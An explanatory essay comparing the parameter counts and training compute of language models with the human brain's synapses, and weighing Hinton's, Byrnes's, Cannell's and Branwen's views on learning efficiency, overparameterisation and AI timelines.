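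Geoffrey Hinton said in a television interview with Scott Pelley, excerpted on the website Digital Scholarship, that the biggest chatbots had about a trillion connections and the brain about 100 trillion, yet a chatbot knew far more than any person. He took this to suggest that the chatbot had "a much better way of getting knowledge into those connections".

The first part of the argument is sound. A trillion parameters can hold more facts than any person knows, so the number of facts people know can't be why the brain needs 100 trillion synapses. The second part doesn't follow, since a chatbot may know more simply because it has read more. Someone who read constantly for 32 years would get through about two billion tokens, which take up 4 gigabytes at 16 bits each. Remembering every word would use about a 15,000th of the 59 terabytes that the brain's synapses might store, so people run out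 of time to read long before they run out of storage.

To show that models have a better learning method, Hinton would need evidence that they learn more than people from the same material. The evidence Branwen collects suggests the two are roughly equal in narrow comparisons. GPT-3 could pick up a new task from a few examples. Researchers have tested whether models can learn to translate an unfamiliar language from a single grammar book, and have compared the eyesight of chicks raised in virtual reality with that of a transformer. But such tests measure preparation as well as the learning method, because GPT-3 had read 300 billion tokens before it saw its few examples, and a person who learns from a few examples has years of experience.

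Branwen also points out that researchers have proposed many learning rules a brain could plausibly use, and that networks trained with them do no better than networks trained with backpropagation, and often do worse. One would expect this if Hinton is right, but also if nobody has yet found the rule the brain uses.

### Byrnes: GPT-3 does only part of what a brain does

Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, thought GPT-3 already did its task at least as well as people do, and that human brains also do other things. He also thought 100 trillion parameters was far more than human-level AI would need, though he admitted he had overstated the case in an earlier post.

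His first point leaves most of the gap unexplained. Like Millidge, Byrnes counted only the language areas, which he took to be about a tenth of the cortex. If the cortex has 150 trillion synapses, the language areas have 15 trillion, which is still 86 times GPT-3's parameter count.

Byrnes compared the computation used by GPT-3 and the brain. He guessed that two passes through GPT-3 do about as much useful thinking as the brain's language areas do in 0.3 seconds, with about a tenth as many FLOP. If so, the brain does no more thinking per FLOP than GPT-3, and probably less. He considered 10^14 FLOP/s a very conservative upper limit on what human-level AI would need to run. That is a tenth of Carlsmith's central estimate and about what a single high-end gaming graphics card can do. The weak point is his guess that the two do a similar amount of thinking, which nobody has a way to measure.

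Cannell objected that GPT-3 should be compared only with the brain's language areas, which he said do mostly the same computations. He cited brain-imaging studies in which activity inside language models resembled activity in people's language areas when both processed the same sentences. In his view, enlarging GPT-3 would be like enlarging only the language areas, and would do no more to bring human-level AI closer.

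Byrnes answered with a thought experiment. Suppose the visual cortex worked like an image-recognition network with small sliding filters, but scientists knew only of networks in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer. They would find similar features at similar depths in both and wrongly conclude that the visual cortex was a fully connected network, missing clues such as how much less data the cortex needed. Similar activity is therefore weak evidence that two systems work the same way, or that they should need the same number of connections.

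### Cannell: training compute matters more than size

Cannell thought that parameter and synapse counts were not very important in themselves. In a 2022 essay he argued that the ability of a well-designed network, living or artificial, rises with the total computation it performs while learning, which is its speed multiplied by its training time. A small network that trains for a long time can then match a large one that trains briefly. He estimated the figures for a range of animals and AI systems, including these:

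| System | Computation while learning (operations) | Capacity (bits) | Data (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeybee brain | 10^17 | 10^10 | 10^12 |
| Cat brain | 2 × 10^21 | 10^13 | 10^13 |
| Raven brain | 2 × 10^22 | 2 × 10^13 | 10^14 |
| GPT-3 | 3 × 10^23 | 3 × 10^12 | 5 × 10^12 |
| Chinchilla | 6 × 10^23 | 2 × 10^12 | 10^13 |
| Human language areas | 10^24 | 10^14 | 6 × 10^10 or 10^15 |
| Whole human brain | 10^25 | 10^15 | 10^16 |

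The lower data figure for the language areas is about the size of 4 billion tokens, so it probably counts words alone. On that figure, GPT-3 had about a thirtieth of the language areas' capacity but was trained on 80 times as much language, and its total computation was within a factor of about three of theirs, so its skill with language is not surprising. Cannell extended the growth in training compute to predict that AI would become about as capable as people between 2026 and 2032, and he put the chance of AGI by 2032 at about 75 per cent.

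The match between GPT-3 and the language areas depends on an uncertain estimate of the language areas' lifetime computation. In his later exchange with Byrnes, Cannell put this at only 10^21 to 10^22 FLOP, at least a hundred times lower than the figure in the table. GPT-3 would then have used 30 to 300 times as much computation as the language areas. Cannell's explanation was that the brain gets more from each FLOP because it acts like a much larger network trained on much less data.

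For transformers, though, giving up training data for size works badly. A model 100 times larger than Chinchilla trained on a hundredth as much text would take the same compute, but Hoffmann and colleagues' formula predicts a loss of 2.30 for it, compared with 1.94 for Chinchilla and 2.00 for GPT-3.

Cannell's rule assumes that a network's capacity and its data are roughly in balance. The human brain meets that condition in his table only because he counts everything the senses take in. If Branwen is right that most of this input is redundant, the brain's capacity far exceeds its useful data, and Cannell's rule can't explain why the brain learns so well.

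Total compute also doesn't measure how well developers use it. LLaMA outperformed GPT-3 on most benchmarks with about a quarter of the compute. Cannell's rule can allow for better methods and training text, but his forecast then depends on them as well as on compute.

### Branwen: many synapses because of little data

Branwen thinks the brain's size needs explaining as much as GPT-3's does. He rounds GPT-3 to 0.1 trillion parameters, a thousandth of the brain's 100 trillion synapses. If each synapse is worth many parameters, as he says many results in neuroscience imply, GPT-3 might be only a hundred-thousandth of a brain. Branwen finds both figures hard to accept:

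- If GPT-3 is a hundred-thousandth of a brain, the brain must do more than 99,999 other things that would each take a whole GPT-3, and he can't think what they are.
- If it is a thousandth, brains waste most of their synapses, although evolution should have favoured efficient ones.

Estimates of how much a synapse can store support the second figure more than the first, since they equate a synapse to one or two parameters, perhaps a few, but not a hundred. Branwen gives other evidence that brains have spare capacity. Some children who lose half their brain early in life develop surprisingly well, and differences in brain size between people have only a small effect on intelligence.

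His explanation is that the brain has so many synapses because it has so little data to learn from. A network with more parameters than it needs to fit its training data is *overparameterised*, and larger networks usually learn more from each example than smaller ones. They can also memorise more, which Branwen regards as a danger. When a network can reduce its errors by memorising, training does little to push it towards the rule behind the examples.

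He draws on an effect called *grokking*, which researchers at OpenAI described in 2022:

1. They trained a small network on some of the answers to a simple arithmetic problem.
2. The network soon memorised those answers but failed on the ones it had not seen.
3. They kept training it long after its error on the memorised answers had reached zero, while a penalty on large weights made memorising costly.
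4. Sometimes the network then began to get the unseen answers right, because it had found a rule that replaced the memorised list.

Branwen suggests that childhood is a slow version of this, in which a huge network keeps returning to a small amount of varied experience until it finds general rules. This would explain why people forget most of what they read and know far less than a chatbot, yet make fewer absurd mistakes. Language models, by contrast, have on this account read so much that they can get by on memory and rough patterns.

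He proposes training a dense model with more than 10 trillion parameters, and perhaps more than 100 trillion, on about 100 million carefully chosen words. Training would alternate between large and small adjustments to move the model away from solutions based on memorising. One pass over the text would take 100 trillion parameters × 130 million tokens × 6 FLOP, or about 8 × 10^22 FLOP, a quarter of what GPT-3 took. Grok 4's training compute would be enough for about 6,400 passes. As a smaller first test, he suggests training small models on arithmetic and checking whether they improve faster on the hardest 0.1 per cent of problems.

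Branwen himself labels his confidence in the essay "unlikely".

### Replies to Branwen

In *Overtraining as the path to human-like AI*, a 2026 reply, the blogger Sean Goedecke sets aside the comparison with brains but still thinks the idea is worth trying. He argues that better generalisation is possible because people generalise better than current models do. He also argues that AI companies have been doing the opposite of what Branwen recommends, training fairly small models on enormous amounts of text. He cites an estimate that the experiment would cost $3 billion to $10 billion. He thinks companies might hesitate because the training run would look like a failure for weeks or months before it succeeded, if it ever did.

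Goedecke also gives two pieces of evidence against the idea. After four years of BabyLM, nobody seems to have produced a model that generalises far better than the others. A separate team trained a 9-billion-parameter model on limited text and saw no large jump in generalisation either. He expects Branwen to answer that these models are far too small. That may be true, since 9 billion is about 1/11,000 of 100 trillion, but then only a very expensive experiment could count against the idea.

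Another objection, raised on LessWrong, uses the Chinchilla formula. Parameters and text contribute separately to the loss in that formula, so extra parameters can make up for only some of the missing text. Even with unlimited parameters, a model would need 320 billion tokens to match Chinchilla, about a quarter of what Chinchilla was trained on. For a model that splits its compute as the formula recommends, the largest possible saving in text is about ninefold. People read thousands of times less text than models are trained on, so size alone could not make up the difference.

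Branwen replied that the formula describes one design, trained on ordinary text by researchers who were trying to save compute, not data. He said others had since cut the text needed about tenfold by training on the same text several times with stronger penalties against memorising. The formula is still the best quantitative evidence available, and it counts against his view, though his objection is reasonable because Kaplan's rule also failed outside the range its creators had tested.

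Two other commenters offered reasons why the brain might not owe its abilities to overparameterisation. One thought that a network with well-chosen penalties can learn general rules smoothly, without memorising first or being enormous. The other suggested that evolution gives the brain a good starting point. The genome is too small to store detailed knowledge, but a few compact biases could steer a child's learning towards useful patterns that a language model has to find in large amounts of text.

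### An experiment that would help to decide

Researchers could train networks with 10 billion, 1 trillion and 100 trillion parameters on the same 100 million words, for as long as each kept improving, and test them on unfamiliar problems. The Chinchilla formula predicts almost no benefit from the extra size, with a loss of 4.05 for the smallest network and 3.89 for the largest. If the largest did far better on the unfamiliar problems, Branwen would have strong support. If not, the number of synapses alone could not explain why people need so little text, and the explanation would have to come from the brain's learning method, its starting point or the senses.

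This experiment would not test Byrnes's view, which depends on whether models would gain the abilities they lack by being made larger or by having something new added. Goedecke thinks the biggest recent advances came from training models to reason step by step and from better training by trial and error. That fits the view that language models were missing something other than size, but it does not show that the brain has what they were missing.

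### The same ratio and opposite forecasts

People who think the brain's size is unnecessary can use the ratio to argue for short AI timelines. If transformers are 10 to 100 times more parameter-efficient than the brain, a network with 1 trillion to 10 trillion parameters would match 100 trillion synapses, and companies have already built models in that range. Goedecke puts Kimi K3, a 2026 successor to Kimi K2, at just under 3 trillion parameters in total, though only 50 billion are active for each token. The novelist Robin Sloan (2026), in *The secret of lightness*, expects that a capable reasoning program will eventually need only about 30 billion parameters, though he treats the brain's hundreds of trillions of synapses as a fair objection.

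Alexander used the ratio to argue that language models still had a lot of room to improve. On his blog, Astral Codex Ten, he replied to Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who took the mistakes of GPT-2 and GPT-3 as a sign that such models would never reason properly. Alexander calls 100 trillion the "irresponsible" answer to how many parameters the brain has, but uses it. By that estimate, GPT-2 was about 100,000 times smaller than the brain and could hardly reason, while GPT-3 was 1,000 times smaller and did noticeably better. He therefore thought it was too early to conclude that a larger model would fail. His argument is a good reason not to rule out success, but it also suggests a long wait if a model has to be as large as the brain.

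Some people argued for such a wait after OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The model was much larger than GPT-4, but many people found the improvement disappointing. OpenAI did not publish its size, but a participant in a LessWrong discussion accepted a guess of 10 trillion parameters, a tenth of the usual estimate of the brain's synapse count. The participant argued that a person born with a tenth of the normal amount of brain tissue would probably have a learning disability that affected how well they could generalise. On this view, GPT-4.5 fell short because it was still too small.

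The comparison with brain tissue is weak because a person with so little of it would also have trouble seeing, moving and remembering, and those problems don't explain a language model's mistakes. Goedecke drew a different lesson from GPT-4.5, that simply making models larger had stopped working. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much of GPT-4.5's disappointing performance came from its size, its training text or its training method.

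Another participant estimated what it would take to build a mixture-of-experts model with 250 trillion parameters, 8 trillion of them active for each token. Training it efficiently would take 2,700 trillion tokens, far more than people have written, and about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, 400 times Grok 4's total. The participant estimated that the computing system would cost $300 billion if built with the hardware expected in 2029. Branwen's experiment would train a network of similar size for perhaps a thirtieth of that cost or less, because it would use only 100 million words. So even if human-level AI needs as many parameters as the brain has synapses, when it arrives depends mostly on how much text such a network needs.
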